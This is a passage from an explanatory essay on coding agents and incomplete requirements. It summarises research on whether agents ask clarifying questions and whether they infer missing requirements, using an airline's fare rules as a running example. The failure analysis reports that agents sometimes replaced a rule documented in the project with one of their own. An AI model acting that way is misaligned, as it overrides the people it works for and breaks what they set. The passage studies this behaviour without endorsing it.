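Some gaps in the requirements become apparent only after the agent has started work, when it could ask somebody about them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with coding agents. A language model shortened the descriptions of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out details such as error messages. Six models then tried to fix the problems in three settings: with the full description, with only the short one, and with the short one plus a simulated user who had the full description and could answer questions.

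Asking questions raised every model's success rate, by up to 74% compared with working from the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

In that experiment, the instructions required the models to ask questions. Without that requirement, they almost always went ahead without asking. In a second experiment, the researchers gave models a mixture of full and short descriptions and let them decide whether to ask. When told that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 89% of cases. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and Llama asked questions on 93% of the full descriptions, which needed none.

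These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may judge better. But the short descriptions were obviously incomplete, while the airline's upgrade rules look complete until somebody combines two clauses, so an agent may find it harder to notice that it should ask about them.

### Agents that infer what is missing

An agent can sometimes work out a missing requirement without asking. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 100 real conversations with coding agents and found that 56% of first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added afterwards, 52% could have been inferred from what the agent had already seen.

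Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks to test this ability. In one example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The records show that the first payment usually went through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice.

Each task has five true requirements, which software can check and which the agent can discover from the project's files, records or experiments. The simulated user knows only some of them and may be wrong about the cause of the problem. The first instruction covers none of the five in 39% of tasks and never more than two. If the agent's work fails, the user sees a consequence, such as a double charge, and writes a new instruction. The agent gets up to four attempts.

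The researchers tested twelve models. This table shows the range for the eight strongest, where success means meeting all five requirements:

| What the agent received | Success on first attempt | Success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All the requirements | 61–83% | Not tested |
| A partial instruction, to treat as evidence | 3–28% | 23–63% |
| A partial instruction, to follow literally | 0–19% | 6–39% |

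Each of the eight models had a first-attempt success rate 53 to 67 percentage points lower when it received a partial instruction instead of all the requirements. The models could usually do the work but often failed to find out what was required. Writing a plan first did not increase the success rate of any of the three models tested this way.

After a user reported a problem, the agents met the underlying requirement on the next attempt in 45% of cases and on the attempt after that in 15%. They often fixed the reported incident without finding the rule behind it.

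The researchers also examined 100 failures. In 25, the agent had replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 10, it had followed the user's mistaken belief even though records contradicted it. Telling agents to rely less on the user's instructions might reduce the second kind of error but increase the first.

This benchmark tests a different problem from the airline's. Human reviewers checked that the evidence in each task pointed to a single required behavior, so the agent had to find an answer that already existed. An airline agent could also look up how staff handled earlier upgrades, but there may be no answer to find if staff handled them inconsistently or the departments never decided.

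### Who can answer the question?

Questions take up the user's time, and some agents ask more than they need to. In the experiments by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four to get a similar amount of information. Claude looked through the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

The user may not know the answer either. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting the problem wouldn't know. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the simulated user answers from a partial understanding, so asking can't reveal a requirement the user has never thought of.

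Even a confident answer may come from someone with no authority to give it. A programmer's client can usually decide what the program should do, but an airline's customer can't decide what the fare rules mean, and has an interest in the answer. A supervisor would be a better person to ask, but one from customer service might allow a flight change and one from revenue might refuse it, so two customers with identical bookings could get different results depending on who was on duty.

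The airline could apply a supervisor's answer only to the conversation in which the agent asked. It could also log each question with the clause that prompted it. If the same clause keeps prompting questions, both departments should agree on its meaning and add that to the rule text.
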